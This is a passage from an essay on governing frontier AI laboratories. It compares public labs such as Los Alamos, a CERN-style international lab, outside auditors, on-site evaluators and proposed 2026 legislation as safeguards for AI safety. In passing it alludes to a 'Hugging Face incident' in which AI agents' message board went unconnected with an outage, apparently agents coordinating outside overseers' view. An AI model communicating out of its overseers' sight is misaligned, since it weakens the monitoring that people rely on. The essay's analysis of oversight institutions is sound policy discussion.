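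This arrangement separates the people who do the work from the organization responsible for it, so the government can dismiss a failing operator without dispersing the scientists. OpenAI's board had no comparable option in 2023, when the staff could follow the chief executive to Microsoft. A government weapons laboratory has no nearby rival that can legally offer its designers the same work.

Los Alamos has nevertheless had serious crises. In 2004 its director stopped almost all work for weeks, and some of it for months, over safety lapses and missing computer disks that turned out never to have existed. In 2013 another director halted most operations in the plutonium facility, which took years to restart fully. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, later reported that many of the engineers responsible for preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions had left,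 frustrated that managers ignored their advice. Safety specialists had resigned from a publicly owned laboratory much as they did from OpenAI. In 2014 a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and closed the repository for almost three years.

Government laboratories are also exposed to politics. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, and reversed most of the dismissals within days. That October the agency sent about 1,400 employees home without pay because Congress had not passed a budget. A government AI laboratory could likewise lose its monitoring staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

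Public ownership would remove the pressure to make money, but not the pressure to hurry. NASA had no shareholders in 1986, but the pressure to keep to its launch schedule was enough to make managers discount the engineers' warnings about Challenger. A government that believed it was in a race with China could push a laboratory at least as hard as investors push a company.

### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AI laboratory. Twelve countries founded it by treaty in 1954, and 25 now belong. Each member has one vote on the governing council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The council appoints the director-general, usually for five years, so changes of leader are routine and scheduled. No member state can take over the laboratory, and it would probably survive any single departure.

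CERN has survived several shocks. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. In 2001 the laboratory found that its new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned, and had to reorganize its budget and borrow. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam circulated, an electrical fault damaged dozens of the accelerator's magnets and shut it down for more than a year. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, and several hundred scientists with ties to Russian institutes lost their access.

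CERN's institutional form does seem able to keep a mission going through political and technical trouble. But CERN's work makes this unusually easy. Its treaty forbids military research and requires it to publish its results. No country gains a decisive advantage over others by discovering a particle first, so members have little reason to cheat or withdraw. A laboratory that trained the most capable AI models would have to keep them secret to prevent theft, while sharing control of them among governments that spy on one another.

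*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers a more modest project, in which countries would cooperate on safety research without building the most powerful models. They warn that such a project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and might struggle to get access to the companies' models. The project would avoid the worst disputes over control, but the companies would still decide what to release.

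Time may be an even bigger obstacle. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the forecasters mentioned earlier expect, a new treaty organization will not be ready. It could still be useful in later decades or during a negotiated slowdown. In either case, governments would also have to restrict private companies, since a cautious international laboratory does little good if a less cautious company is ahead of it.

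### Putting safety in outside hands

Changing a company's internal structure does not address competition. Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026 even though its chief executive and founders had not changed. Some people therefore want safety to depend on outside bodies that would do the same job whoever ran the company.

Independent auditors are the most familiar kind of outside check. With the access that Brundage and colleagues propose, they could discover a broken promise long before a resignation revealed it. But auditors may be lenient because they want to keep their clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that were found to be false the following year. An AI auditor would be more independent if a regulator chose it or if the company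 could not easily dismiss it.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than auditors who visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and moves them on after a few years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Before the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator who attended different teams' meetings at OpenAI might have connected the agents' message board with the July outage.

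But inspectors on site can miss things too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had inspectors at the plant, and a few months earlier it had agreed to let the owner postpone the inspection that uncovered the damage. Evaluators inside an AI company would also rely on its employees to explain what they saw, and OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may have made such employees more guarded.

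The legislation that Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026 would make several of these arrangements compulsory. It would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Frontier companies would also have to assess their risks, admit evaluators, and wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait could be particularly useful in an internal crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed and rehired Altman within five days, and almost any company could appoint acting leaders and finish a half-completed test within 60 days. A company that pauses now because its head of safety has left falls behind its rivals. If the law required every company to wait, a company that had a crisis during the wait would fall behind much less.

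Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic has an interest in such rules, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The objection would be strong against a law that covered every AI start-up, but it is weaker against rules that apply only to companies already spending billions of dollars on training, because assessments and evaluators would be a small cost for them. Congress could also reduce the danger of capture by having people with no stake in Anthropic write the detailed requirements.

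Another problem is that little of the plan takes effect without Congress. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Its elaborate protection from investors evidently doesn't make it willing to fall behind alone. Anthropic's leaders may be right that falling behind would only give the lead to a less careful company, but in that case stability at one company can't replace a rule for all of them.

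Outside bodies have crises of their own. The US government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in 2025 a new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. An outside body's power to block dangerous training could lapse after an election, or a government could use it against a company for political reasons. Spreading oversight among a regulator, private auditors and state attorneys general, for example, would help because they answer to different people. Each would have to collect its own evidence, because reviewers who rely on the same company report can all make the same mistake.

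Some safety work can't move outside the company at all. An outside body can forbid a release or report that a team has not received its computing power, but it can't easily spend four years on alignment research with models that only the company has. Such research still needs people inside who know the models and leaders who keep funding it when nobody is checking.
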